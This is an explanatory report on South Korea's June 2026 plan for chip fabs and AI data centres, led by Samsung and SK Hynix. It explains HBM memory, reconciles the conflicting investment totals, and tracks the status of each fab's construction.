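# Samsung and SK Hynix chip fabs in South Korea's $880 billion AI plan

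## Memory chips, AI and the plan of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 South Korea's government announced that companies would invest at least 1,350 trillion won, about $880 billion, in chip factories and AI data centres. The largest item, at 800 trillion won, is a new complex of four memory-chip factories in the southwest. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix would build two each. Both companies already run large factories nearer Seoul and are adding more there under separate plans, which are not included in the $880 billion.

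### Three kinds of memory

DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. Each cell stores one bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing it, and the contents are lost when the power is cut. NAND, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its charge without power and fits more bits into the same area, but it is slower, especially at writing.

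High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM. The maker places several DRAM dies (pieces of silicon cut from a larger disc) on top of a logic die, which coordinates the flow of data and corrects errors (SiliconANGLE, *South Korea launches $584B chip manufacturing initiative with Samsung, SK hynix*, 2026). The stack sits right beside an AI processor, in the same package.

High-bandwidth flash, a product that memory makers have proposed, shows how DRAM and NAND differ. It is an HBM stack with NAND in place of the DRAM. According to *SlipStream* (2026), such a stack has 16 times the capacity of HBM and reads about as fast, but writes 100 to 1,000 times more slowly. It could hold the fixed part of an AI model, but would be poorly suited to data that changes with every word the model produces.

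### Why an AI processor needs HBM beside it

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. It produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the processor has to fetch weights from memory again for each new token. *BOOST* (2026) puts the weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, at 670 gigabytes, and the memory needed to keep track of a long conversation at about one gigabyte per user.

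The processor does very little arithmetic with each weight it fetches, so it spends much of its time waiting. Take a stack that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, a speed that *TileLens* (2026) treats as comparable to HBM's. One such stack would need about 0.4 seconds to hand over all of R1's weights once, which works out at two or three tokens a second. Eight stacks reading side by side would need about a twentieth of a second. (The sum is crude. R1 uses only part of its weights for any one token, though a server that answers many people at once ends up reading most of them, and operators spread a model of this size over several processors.)

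HBM is fast largely because its connection to the processor is wide. The newest generation, HBM4, has a 2,048-bit connection, against 64 bits for an ordinary memory module. Wiring that dense only works over very short distances, so the stacks have to sit next to the processor. Processors also need more stacks as they get faster. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at one standard kind of arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Nvidia put four HBM stacks on its Volta processor and puts eight on Blackwell and Rubin.

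The supply of memory can limit how many AI processors the industry makes. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory limits these chips more than arithmetic does, and that shortages of HBM and of the capacity to package it have repeatedly held back production.

### What a fab does, and why HBM fills it up

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 millimetres across in modern memory plants. Machines repeatedly lay down films of material, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted parts, until each wafer carries hundreds of identical chips, called dies. The industry calls this work the front end. The back end is packaging, which involves cutting up the wafers, then stacking, bonding and testing the dies. The front-end machines stand in a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in its air,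 because a speck can ruin a die. A large fab usually opens its cleanrooms one after another as the owner buys machines for them.

Memory fabs are usually measured by how many wafers they can start in a month. This measure overstates a fab's HBM output, because a wafer yields far fewer usable bits as HBM than as ordinary DRAM. In 2024 SK Hynix stated that HBM needs at least twice the production capacity for the same output. By June 2026 the American memory maker Micron put the ratio at more than three times the wafer capacity per bit, and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). Both figures come from manufacturers describing their own business, and they are two years apart, so they are better evidence that the ratio is rising than of its exact size.

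Part of the explanation is area. To connect the dies in a stack, the maker drills vertical electrodes through them, known as through-silicon vias, and there can be thousands of these in one design. They take up room that could have held memory cells, and so does the circuitry for the wide connection. Another part is waste. Suppose each of twelve dies goes into a stack with a 99% chance of success. Then only about 89% of the stacks work, and every failed stack takes good dies down with it. (The 99% is an illustration; makers guard their real yields.)

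Through-silicon vias also need their own floor space, because they add process steps that each need machines. This affected SK Hynix's choice of Cheongju in 2024 for M15X, a new DRAM fab. The company noted that the older M15 fab nearby was already expanding its via capacity.

The ratio also affects people who never buy an AI chip. If a company with a fixed number of wafers moves a fifth of them from ordinary DRAM to HBM at three to one, its total output in bits drops by about 13%. Makers can recover some of that output with finer manufacturing processes. Building new cleanrooms is a more direct solution but takes years.

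### Two companies and two sites called Yongin

Samsung and SK Hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, Associated Press, 2026). Samsung, which also makes processors, leads in DRAM and flash, according to SiliconANGLE. SK Hynix makes only memory and supplies more than half of the world's HBM.

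The sites that Samsung and SK Hynix had or were planning before the June announcement are in Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, and the Chungcheong region to its south.

| Site | Region | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icheon | Gyeonggi | SK Hynix | Front-end memory fabs, among them M14 and M16 |
| Yongin Semiconductor Cluster | Gyeonggi | SK Hynix | Four front-end fabs, Y1 to Y4 |
| Cheongju | North Chungcheong | SK Hynix | Front-end fabs, among them M15 and M15X |
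| Hwaseong | Gyeonggi | Samsung | Older front-end fabs |
| Pyeongtaek | Gyeonggi | Samsung | Main front-end base, still growing |
| Yongin National Industrial Complex | Gyeonggi | Samsung | Six planned front-end fabs |
| Cheonan and Onyang | South Chungcheong | Samsung | Packaging, including HBM |

Yongin appears twice, and the two sites have nothing to do with each other beyond the name of the city. The Yongin Semiconductor Cluster belongs to SK Hynix. The Yongin National Industrial Complex is Samsung's, and it goes back to a government scheme of March 2023 that Smart City Korea's *300 trillion won, creating the world’s largest ‘high-tech system semiconductor cluster’* (2023) describes. ("System semiconductor" is the Korean term for chips other than memory, which is what the government had in mind for the place at the time.)

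The government wants to bring forward the last fab at both Samsung's national complex and SK Hynix's cluster, but news reports confuse the two sites' dates. In July the accounting firm Samil PwC's *Q&A로보는 '3대메가프로젝트'* (2026) gave the targets as seven years sooner for Samsung and twelve for SK Hynix, which now aims to finish its fourth fab at Yongin by 2033 rather than 2045. The Herald's Bae (2026), in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, gave the saving as "up to 12 years" but named only the national complex. The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026) made a larger error, attaching the twelve years to "the new fabs" straight after a passage about the southwest.

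### The announcement of 29 June

President Lee Jae Myung presented the plan at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. According to the government's own account, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), beside him were Samsung Electronics chairman Lee Jae-yong, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won, finance minister Koo Yun Cheol and science minister Bae Kyunghoon. SK Hynix is part of the SK Group conglomerate. The president called the two chairmen "national heroes".

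The government divided the plan into three "mega projects": semiconductors, physical AI (mostly robots) and AI data centres. The semiconductor project centres on the southwestern fabs, with packaging in Chungcheong and materials, parts and equipment in the southeast. It also includes faster schedules at Yongin and elsewhere near Seoul, which the government hopes will double memory capacity in five years. For the data centres, SK, the conglomerate GS and the internet company Naver would spend about 550 trillion won on an initial 8.4 gigawatts.

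The $880 billion total includes only two of those items: 800 trillion won for the four fabs and 550 trillion won for data centres. Lee and Choi add them to reach "at least 1,350 trillion won" in their Bloomberg article, *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea's AI lead*. Other totals from the same weeks differ because they include different items.

| Total, trillion won | Source | What it contains |
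|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | Lee and Choi | Southwestern fabs (800), data centres (550) |
| 1,461 | Samil PwC | The same, plus Chungcheong packaging (81) and research on next-generation chips (30) |
| 1,558 | Theresia | No breakdown |
| About 900 | SiliconANGLE | Chips only: southwestern fabs (800), packaging (81), local governments (up to 20) |

*South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026), a Reuters story published in the South China Morning Post, gave a headline total a third lower than Bloomberg's. At that day's exchange rate, it comes to a little under 890 trillion won, so it probably covers the chip projects but not the data centres. Two weeks later, *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026), in Financial News, reported that the government expected about 957 trillion won of private investment. These totals may cover different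 projects, so the differences between them don't necessarily mean that the plan has grown or shrunk.

By the 1,350 trillion won calculation, the $880 billion excludes the fabs at Yongin, Pyeongtaek and Cheongju, because its two parts already make up the full amount. Samil PwC also lists the companies' plans for those three places in a separate column from the government's items. It warns that the columns overlap in places (the southwestern fabs appear in both), so adding them together would count some investments twice. Reuters likewise reported that SK Hynix's 400 trillion won for the southwest was in addition to its investments at Yongin and Cheongju. The $880 billion also excludes the packaging lines in Chungcheong.

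The headline figure is a bad guide to how much new memory is coming and when, because it includes the fabs furthest from production and omits those already under construction.

Most of the plan's money is to come from companies. Jun (2026) reported in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* that the government's budget proposal for 2027 sets aside 21.3 trillion won for the three mega projects. That is under 2% of the corporate sum, though it covers one year and the corporate sum covers many. The corporate funding for data centres is not fully settled either. SK Telecom, an SK affiliate, said it was considering foreign partners and overseas capital to pay for its projects.

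The $880 billion is close to half of South Korea's 2024 GDP, which was under $1.9 trillion. Lee and Choi wrongly put it at about 5%, a figure that The Next Web and many others copied. Five per cent is roughly the yearly share if companies spread the spending over ten years.

### Why the southwest

The government gave two reasons for going there, and they are worth keeping apart because only one of them is about chips.

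The industrial reason is that the area around Seoul is filling up. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan said a single production base in the capital region was no longer enough, citing limits on power and water. Officials and business experts told the Associated Press that existing complexes in Gyeonggi may reach capacity sooner than expected.

The regional reason predates the chip boom. President Lee had pledged to narrow the gap between greater Seoul and the rest of the country, and the day before the briefing he wrote of a history of "severe imbalances and discrimination" in South Korea's development. The southwest, also known as Honam, includes the city of Gwangju and the two Jeolla provinces. Kim noted that it lacks major industrial hubs and has long lagged economically. It has also long been a political base for the president's Democratic Party. Lee and Choi cited a Gallup Korea poll in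 which the president's approval rating had fallen to its lowest since he took office.

None of this proves that the site was chosen for political reasons. But a shortage of power and water near Seoul is a reason to build elsewhere and does not by itself explain the choice of Gwangju. Samsung said it was considering the city because it expected the government to help with electricity, water, workers and living conditions. On that account, the state's help is a large part of the site's appeal, and Samsung's interest depends on receiving it. Chey, speaking for SK Hynix, did not name a location that day.

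### Pledged, approved, under construction

Because the sums are so large and the dates so far off, it helps to sort the fabs by how far along each one is. A fab is *pledged* when the company has announced that it intends to build it, *approved* when the company's board or management committee has authorised it with a sum and dates, and *under construction* when builders are at work on the site.

When SK Hynix's board approved the M15X fab in Cheongju in 2024, the company set aside about 5.3 trillion won for construction, which was to start at the end of April and finish in November 2025. It expected to spend more than 20 trillion won there in the long run. Most of the difference is for machinery. The 5.3 trillion won covered the shell, the industry's term for the building and its utilities without the production machines, which the company planned to add gradually. An approved fab, even a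 finished one, can therefore stand partly empty while its owner watches the market.

On 29 June, Samsung and SK Hynix pledged to build the four southwestern fabs. SK Hynix said it would build its half in stages, depending on demand and on board approvals it had yet to receive. Neither company gave a completion date.

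## What the companies said they would spend

Samsung and SK Hynix each published a spending plan on the day of the briefing. Both plans are far larger than the 800 trillion won for the southwest because they also cover the fabs near Seoul and in Chungcheong. Both plans also have conditions that most headlines left out.

### Samsung's 2,450 trillion won

Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) is a regulatory form of about a page. The company entered a "domestic investment vision" that runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2040 and costs about 2,450 trillion won, of which about 2,100 trillion is for semiconductors. Samsung listed 1,650 trillion won for "the Yongin semiconductor cluster and existing semiconductor complexes" and 400 trillion for Gwangju. (The Yongin cluster here is Samsung's national complex, not SK Hynix's site.)

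Those two chip items add up to 2,050 trillion won, which is 50 trillion short of the chip total. The HBM fabs at Cheonan and Onyang probably account for the gap. Samsung listed them on the form without a price, and Reuters reported a budget of 56 trillion won for them the same day. The other 350 trillion won goes to the rest of the company, which makes phones, appliances and displays and plans a production line for humanoid robots in Gumi.

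Samsung counted from 1 January, so its figure includes half a year of spending that had already happened. Its chip total also covers the construction under way at Pyeongtaek. The 2,450 trillion won is therefore all the domestic investment the company expects to make over fifteen years, on both existing and new projects.

Spread evenly, the 2,450 trillion won comes to about 163 trillion won a year. In March Samsung had said it would spend more than 110 trillion won in 2026, including research and development, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Invest Over 110 Trillion Won This Year* (2026). Samsung didn't specify on the June form whether the 2,450 trillion also includes research. If it doesn't, the increase from current spending is larger than the difference between those two figures. The company also gave no yearly breakdown, so it could spend well below the average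 for a decade and still claim to be on plan.

On the form, Samsung entered a dash for the date of the board's resolution and another under "risk factors", and left the date of the next progress report blank. At the bottom, it described the plan as "a guideline for reference" that may change with the market and the company's own business.

### SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion won

SK Hynix announced its plan through its newsroom. *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won* (Song, 2026) lists 600 trillion won for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for the southwest. To justify the investment, the company forecast that spending on AI data centres will grow about sevenfold by 2030 and said that HBM takes up more wafers and floor space.

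SK Hynix wants to finish building its fourth Yongin fab by 2033 and will keep installing machines in all four fabs after that. It did not say what year it would finish spending the 600 trillion won. At an event on 2 July, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung split the Cheongju money into 80 trillion won for a NAND factory by 2029 and 20 trillion for a packaging plant by late 2027, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to spend $64 billion on memory chip plants* (2026).

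The Next Web gave 2035 as the end date for the whole 1,100 trillion won. That is hard to reconcile with SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won's statement at the briefing that the group expected to invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in South Korea over the next ten years. That rate would total a little over 1,000 trillion won, but SK Group announced 2,100 trillion, with 1,100 trillion for SK Hynix's chips and 1,000 trillion for data centres. "More than" allows for a higher total, but probably not double. More likely, a good part of the money will come after 2035, or from the outside partners that SK Telecom hopes to find for the data centres.

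SK Hynix said it would pay for the chip plan out of operating cash flow (the cash its business brings in before investment) and would adjust the size and timing of the spending to market conditions. The company's American share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), has the figures needed to test this.

| Period | Operating cash flow, trillion won | Capital spending, trillion won |
|---|---|---|
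| 2023 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 15.9 |
| 2025 | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 26.3 | 7.7 |

At its 2025 rate of capital spending, SK Hynix would take forty years to spend 1,100 trillion won. But its cash flow is growing much faster than its spending. If every quarter were as good as the first quarter of 2026, and the company put all its operating cash into fabs, it could cover the plan in a little over ten years. In 2023, however, it lost 9.1 trillion won and spent about twice as much on plant as its operations brought in. The plan is affordable if something like the present boom lasts, and the condition about adjusting to the market allows for the possibility that it won't.

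SK hynix is also raising money by selling new shares in the United States. In the July prospectus, it estimated that the sale would bring in about $28 billion, or 43 trillion won, for general purposes including capital spending. *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company had earmarked the proceeds for the Yongin and Cheongju fabs and for extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The proceeds would equal only about 4% of the 1,100 trillion won, but they mean that operating cash flow is not the only source of funding.

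### Which total counts what

News outlets reported totals for the plan ranging from $518 billion to $3.25 trillion. Most of the difference comes from what each outlet counted, and simple arithmetic reconciles nearly all the figures.

The two closest totals, "over $576 billion" from Reuters and $584 billion from SiliconANGLE, almost certainly cover the same three items. Both outlets reported the southwestern fabs and the Chungcheong packaging, which together come to 881 trillion won. Gwangju and South Jeolla Province would add between 5 and 20 trillion. That puts the sum between 886 trillion won, about $574 billion at that day's rate, and 901 trillion, or $584 billion.

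*South Korea's southwest chip hub grows from memory fabs* (Wang, 2026) reported a third, similar-looking figure of 896 trillion won, or about $581 billion. It isn't comparable because it covers only what SK, Samsung and the American packaging company Amkor plan to spend in the southwest, and it includes data centres and packaging as well as memory fabs.

The trillion-dollar totals also include the companies' plans for their older sites. On 2 July Reuters put the combined plan of Samsung and SK Hynix at $2.1 trillion. It gave no breakdown, but Samsung's 2,100 trillion won for chips and SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion add up to 3,200 trillion won, which is roughly that amount. Argus Media's *S Korea’s Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) used a larger figure for Samsung, 2,655 trillion won, which is the plan for the whole Samsung Group, including Samsung Electronics. NSP News' *Samsung,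 To Invest KRW 2,655 Trillion in Future Industries in Korea* (2026) reports that the group's plan also covers batteries, solar power, hydrogen and a shipbuilding base at Geoje, so the Argus total includes spending on more than chips.

The largest total comes from Yang (2026), whose *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* puts public and private investment at nearly 5,000 trillion won without itemising it. Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026) gets its headline figure by adding Samsung Group's 2,655 trillion won to SK Group's 2,100 trillion. Yang's figure probably adds some government money and other companies' projects to that sum.

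| Figure | Trillion won | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 800 | Kim | The four southwestern fabs |
| $576 billion | About 890 | Reuters | The four fabs, Chungcheong packaging and probably the low end of the local governments' money |
| $581 billion | 896 | Wang | Fabs, data centres and packaging, in the southwest only |
| $584 billion | About 900 | SiliconANGLE | The four fabs, Chungcheong packaging and the high end of the local governments' money |
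| $880 billion | 1,350 | Lee and Choi | The four fabs and the first phase of data centres |
| $2.1 trillion | About 3,200 | Reuters | Probably all of Samsung's and SK Hynix's domestic chip plans |
| No dollar figure | 2,450 | Samsung | Samsung Electronics, all businesses, 2026 to 2040 |
| $2.3 trillion | 3,755 | Argus Media | Samsung Group, all businesses, and SK Hynix |
| $3.25 trillion | Nearly 5,000 | Yang | Probably Samsung Group, SK Group with its data centres, the state and others |

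The southwestern fabs are in every row, so adding any two rows counts them twice. Three figures are also easy to confuse. Samsung's chip spending and SK Group's total for chips and data centres are both 2,100 trillion won, and the figure for the two chipmakers is $2.1 trillion.

Argus Media converted Samsung's 2,655 trillion won to $1.62 trillion, which implies an exchange rate of about 1,640 won to the dollar on a day when the rate was near 1,540. Chen (2026), in *Samsung commits KRW2,655 trillion to future industries, anchoring new Gwangju fab*, converted the same amount to $1.72 trillion. At Chen's rate, Argus's overall total would be about $2.4 trillion.

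The larger problem is that Samsung's own figures don't match. The group's total is 205 trillion won higher than Samsung Electronics', which could reflect spending by other Samsung companies, but the two also gave different figures for chips. For existing chip clusters, including Pyeongtaek and Yongin, the group gave 2,030 trillion won, while Samsung Electronics gave 1,650 trillion on its disclosure form. With another 400 trillion for Gwangju and 56 trillion for the HBM fabs, the group's chip spending comes to 2,486 trillion won, more than Samsung Electronics expects to spend on everything. The group may have counted research, or affiliates' work at the chip sites, but neither it nor Samsung Electronics explained the 380 trillion won difference for existing clusters. Samsung Electronics' lower figure is safer to use for chips because it comes from a regulatory disclosure with a start and an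 end date.

Some figures from before the briefing are also still circulating. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest $1.3 trillion over 10 years*, relayed Korean press reports that the two groups would announce as much as 2,000 trillion won, with four or five fabs each around Gwangju, and that Samsung alone would pledge more than 1,000 trillion won, or $646 billion. On the day of the briefing, the companies announced two fabs each and much more money. The Next Web still credited Samsung's chairman with a $647 billion pledge, a figure that seems to come from the earlier reports.

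### Why the dollar figure keeps moving

The companies set their plans in won, which has risen a good deal against the dollar since June. SK hynix's prospectus gives a rate of 1,533.44 won to the dollar for Friday 26 June, the last trading day before the briefing. At that rate, 1,350 trillion won is $880 billion. The same sum was worth slightly less in dollars on the day of the briefing, but more on each later date in the table below. The July and August rates in the table are calculated from dollar conversions in news reports.

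| Date in 2026 | Won per dollar | 1,350 trillion won | 800 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June (SK hynix) | 1,533 | $880 billion | $522 billion |
| 29 June (Reuters) | 1,543 | $875 billion | $519 billion |
| Mid-July (Chiang) | 1,503 | $898 billion | $532 billion |
| 7 August (Reuters) | 1,418 | $952 billion | $564 billion |
| Early December | About 1,320 | $1.02 trillion | $606 billion |

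The July exchange rate comes from *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational* (Chiang, 2026), which priced the four fabs at $532.4 billion. News reports from December imply that month's rate. Between June and December, the plan's dollar value rose by about $140 billion, although no one pledged any more won.

The exchange rate also has some effect on the fabs themselves. Chipmakers buy many of their machines abroad, so when the won is strong they can buy more equipment with the same budget in won. But they sell most of their memory in dollars, and a strong won means those sales bring in fewer won. Won are still the better unit for comparing one plan with another.

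### How much of it was new

South Korean governments have presented large chip plans before. In 2021, President Moon Jae-in's administration announced that 153 companies, led by Samsung and SK Hynix, would invest more than 510 trillion won by 2030, as Fortune (2021) reported. In January 2024, the government announced 622 trillion won of private investment by 2047 for 13 new chip plants and three research facilities, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea lays out US$470bil plan to build chipmaking hub* (2024). President Lee's government presented a 700 trillion won chip plan in December 2025, which *Korea unveils $534 bil. plan to lead global chip race* (2025) describes. Adding these plans together would make little sense, since their periods overlap and Samsung and SK Hynix are central to each.

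The 2024 plan is the most useful baseline because it covers many of the same fabs. Abachy, a trade website, divided the plan's 622 trillion won into 500 trillion from Samsung for nine fabs and 122 trillion from SK Hynix for four. Abachy isn't a strong source, and it wrongly described the money as government support, but its two figures sum to the total, and SK Hynix itself put its Yongin investment at 120 trillion won in April 2024.

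Then came a round of announcements on 16 November 2025, after a meeting between the government and business leaders about the tariff talks with the United States. SK Group said that completing all four Yongin fabs would cost about 600 trillion won, as Asia Business Daily reported. So the largest item in SK Hynix's June plan was seven months old, and what changed in June was the finishing date. (The group also promised 128 trillion won of domestic investment by 2028. That sum covers energy and biotechnology as well as chips, and it shouldn't be read as Yongin's old budget.)

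On the same day, Samsung Group promised to invest 450 trillion won over five years, including research, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung to Invest 450 Trillion Won in Korea Over 5 Years*. That averages 90 trillion won a year, and the five years fall almost entirely within the period of the June plan. The November promise is probably out of date, since Samsung Electronics alone planned to spend over 110 trillion won in 2026. If the promise still holds and the group's 2,655 trillion won also runs to 2040, the group would have to spend an average of about 220 trillion won a year in the ten years after 2030.

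With these baselines it is possible to sort the 3,200 trillion won of chip plans, at least roughly.

| Part of the chip plans | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| New projects: southwestern fabs (800), Cheongju NAND factory (80), Samsung's HBM fabs (about 50) | 930 |
| Projects already announced: SK Hynix at Yongin (600), Samsung's plans of 2024 (500), Cheongju packaging plant (about 20) | 1,120 |
| Increase in Samsung's figure for Yongin and its existing complexes since 2024 | 1,150 |

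The packaging plant is in the second row because it is almost certainly P&T7, where SK Hynix broke ground in April. These numbers are approximate because Samsung has spent some of its 500 trillion won since 2024 and the earlier plan ran seven years longer than the new one. Even so, new projects account for a bit less than a third of the total.

In the third row, Samsung more than tripled its figure for Yongin and its existing complexes. It didn't explain on the form how much of the increase is for additional fabs and how much is for fabs that have become larger or more expensive.

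SK Hynix's figures suggest that higher cost per fab can explain much of the increase in its budget. In 2024 it planned to spend 120 trillion won on four fabs at Yongin, or 30 trillion each. It now plans to spend 600 trillion won on four fabs there, or 150 trillion each, and 200 trillion on each fab in the southwest. The fabs have also grown. In November SK Group described the first Yongin fab as the equivalent of six M15X lines. SK Hynix expected to spend more than 20 trillion won on M15X, so six of them would cost more than 120 trillion. This makes 150 trillion won per fab plausible, and it means that the fivefold rise in the Yongin budget is poor evidence of a fivefold rise in planned output.

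### What a disclosure of this kind commits a company to

Samsung made its announcement as a "fair disclosure". Fair disclosure rules are meant to stop a listed company from telling some investors about its plans before others. Samsung therefore had to name the audience (investors and the media), the time (5.10 p.m.) and the event where it was presenting the plan. The disclosure does not commit Samsung to spending the money, and the company explicitly reserved the right to change the plan.

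Reuters reported that SK Hynix warned in a filing the same week that its plans could change with global chip demand and spending by major customers. The company also warned that delays in choosing and securing sites could lead it to postpone the plans.

On 25 February SK Hynix's board approved further spending on the first Yongin fab. The company then disclosed that it would spend 21.6081 trillion won between 1 March 2026 and 31 December 2030, which Bizhankook calculated was about 29% of its equity. SK Hynix gave the figure to the nearest hundred million won, while Samsung rounded its June figures to the nearest ten trillion or more.

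Boards can change their minds too, but then the company has to say so. In July SK Hynix brought forward the schedule for P&T7 and raised the amount its board had approved, which took a new resolution and a new disclosure, according to Financial News (2026). (The English version of that article gives the approved sum as 709.31 billion won. It also gives it as 5.88% of equity, which works out at 7.09 trillion, so the translator seems to have lost a factor of ten.)

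Signed orders are even harder to cancel. According to Bloomingbit, SK Hynix had commitments at the end of March to buy about 51 trillion won of plant and equipment, including 30.9 trillion won for projects it had not yet begun. Three months later it announced a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won. The board has approved more spending since, including 54.3 trillion won in August, but the firm commitments remain a small fraction of the plan.

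Political pressure may hold the companies to their June figures. Three days before the briefing, the presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had promised "very unusual" numbers, and the president bowed deeply to the two chairmen after they announced them. Yang reported that President Lee would oversee the projects personally, with an aide in his office assigned to them full time. An unnamed business source told Financial News that government pressure alone could not decide investments on which a company's survival depends. That may well be true of the fabs themselves, but it is less convincing about the size of the totals, because a company that has reserved the right to change its plan gives up very little by announcing a large one.

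## Fabs approved and under construction

By December 2026, three new front-end fabs were under construction: SK Hynix's Y1 at Yongin and Samsung's P5 Fab 1 and P5 Fab 2 at Pyeongtaek. SK Hynix's board had also approved Y2 at Yongin and M17 at Cheongju, where work is due to start in 2027. The other eight fabs planned for Yongin, two by SK Hynix and six by Samsung, were still pledges.

Most of the projects in the table below predate the June announcement. SK Hynix approved Y2 and M17 in August, but Y2 is one of four fabs it had been planning at Yongin for years, so only M17 is new. The table leaves out the southwestern fabs and the packaging plants in Chungcheong, such as SK Hynix's P&T7 and the HBM line at Onyang, where Samsung broke ground on 12 November (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan*).

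| Fab | Product | Approved, trillion won | Building starts | First cleanroom | Status | Decided before June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, mainly for HBM | 5.3 | April 2024 | Open | Built, nearly full of machines | Yes |
| Y1, Yongin | DRAM | 31 | February 2025 | February 2027 | Under construction | Yes |
| Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | 35.2 | July 2027 | June 2029 | Approved | Planned before, approved after |
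| M17, Cheongju | NAND | 19.1 | February 2027 | December 2028 | Approved | No |
| Y3 and Y4, Yongin | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated; all four fabs built by 2033 | Pledged | Yes, but the 2033 date is new |
| P4, Pyeongtaek | 1c DRAM for HBM | Not published | Existing building | Open | New line under construction | Building yes, line not stated |
| H1, Hwaseong | Ordinary DRAM | Not published | Existing building | Open | Expansion under way | Building yes, expansion not stated |
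| P5 Fab 1, Pyeongtaek | HBM and other DRAM, perhaps more | Not published | 2022, resumed November 2025 | Machines from mid-2027 | Under construction | Yes |
| P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | Same as Fab 1 | Not published | Second half of 2026 | Not stated | Under construction | Planned before |
| Yongin national complex, first fab | Processors or memory | None | 2028 | Operation in October 2029 | Pledged | Yes, but the 2029 date is new |
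| Yongin national complex, other five | Processors and memory | None | Not stated | Not stated; all six built by 2040 | Pledged | Yes, but the 2040 date is new |

### Cheongju

M15X is the furthest along. SK Hynix said on its October earnings call that the fab would reach full capacity by the end of the year (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). According to the company's results statement, the purpose is to make more HBM4 (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). If SK Hynix meets that date, M15X will have taken about 32 months from the start of construction to full capacity. That is a useful yardstick for the larger fabs, for which machine orders have barely begun.

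SK Hynix's board approved 19.1 trillion won on 7 August for M17, the NAND fab that chief executive Kwak Noh-jung had announced on 2 July. According to *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026), the company will break ground in February 2027, open the first cleanroom in December 2028 and continue investing until April 2031. The fab's chips are meant for solid-state drives in AI data centres. Part of the demand for these drives comes from operators that now want to use them to store some of the temporary data a language model generates during a long conversation.

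The Investor gives the floor area as about 681,000 square metres. SK Hynix chose Cheongju because it already has land, power and water there, next to its NAND fabs M11, M12 and M15, and says this will make construction quick. But M17 is scheduled to take 22 months from ground-breaking to first cleanroom, only slightly less than the 23 for Y2 and 24 for Y1, so the site's main advantage is an earlier start.

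### SK Hynix's four fabs at Yongin

*SK하이닉스 용인 팹 속 '트리니티팹'…소부장 '데스밸리' 함께 넘는다* (이, 2026), an Electronic Times report on a November visit to Y1, describes a 14-storey structure as tall as a 50-storey block of flats, where an average of 20,000 people work each day, seven days a week. The construction hoist carries 80 people at once. SK Hynix is reserving about 3,300 square metres inside the fab for Trinity Fab, where Korean makers of machines, parts and materials can test their products under production conditions.

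The approved sum for Y1 has more than tripled, from 9.4 trillion won in July 2024 to 31 trillion in February 2026. Most of the increase probably reflects additional work rather than a cost overrun. SK hynix said the additional 21.6 trillion won would complete the shell and fit out the second to sixth cleanrooms. It had also enlarged the cleanrooms after a change in planning law, and allowed for inflation. The 31 trillion won does not include installing the production machines.

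The Y1 fab consists of two shells, and the first is far ahead of the second. In early November SK Hynix had completed 85.58% of the first phase, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). Workers had finished its frame and were fitting the exterior, pipes and wiring. The waste-water plant was more than 99% complete and the central utility building about 90%. For the second phase, workers had finished the piles and started on the frame, with completion due in June 2028. Since the 85.58% figure covers only half the building, Y1 as a whole is perhaps half built.

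SK Hynix plans to open Y1's first cleanroom in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers eight to ten months later, in the fourth quarter. News reports often treat these as one date, but engineers need the time between them to install and connect the machines and tune the process. If Y2 takes as long, its first cleanroom in June 2029 will lead to production wafers in early 2030. The same gap would put M17's first production wafers in the second half of 2029, but Kwak's target was the first half, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Unveils KRW 100T Cheongju Investment* (2026). He may be right, since M17 will stand beside working NAND lines, or he may have meant the cleanroom.

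Reports differ on when the machine orders began. In July, Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*, relayed a report that SK Hynix was already ordering DRAM equipment for an initial 20,000 wafers a month. In December, 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동*, reported that orders for the main process machines had partly begun in October and were only picking up in December, with the first deliveries expected in early 2027. Both could be true if the July orders were for the machines with the longest waiting times. The initial 20,000 wafers a month is small for a fab with six cleanrooms.

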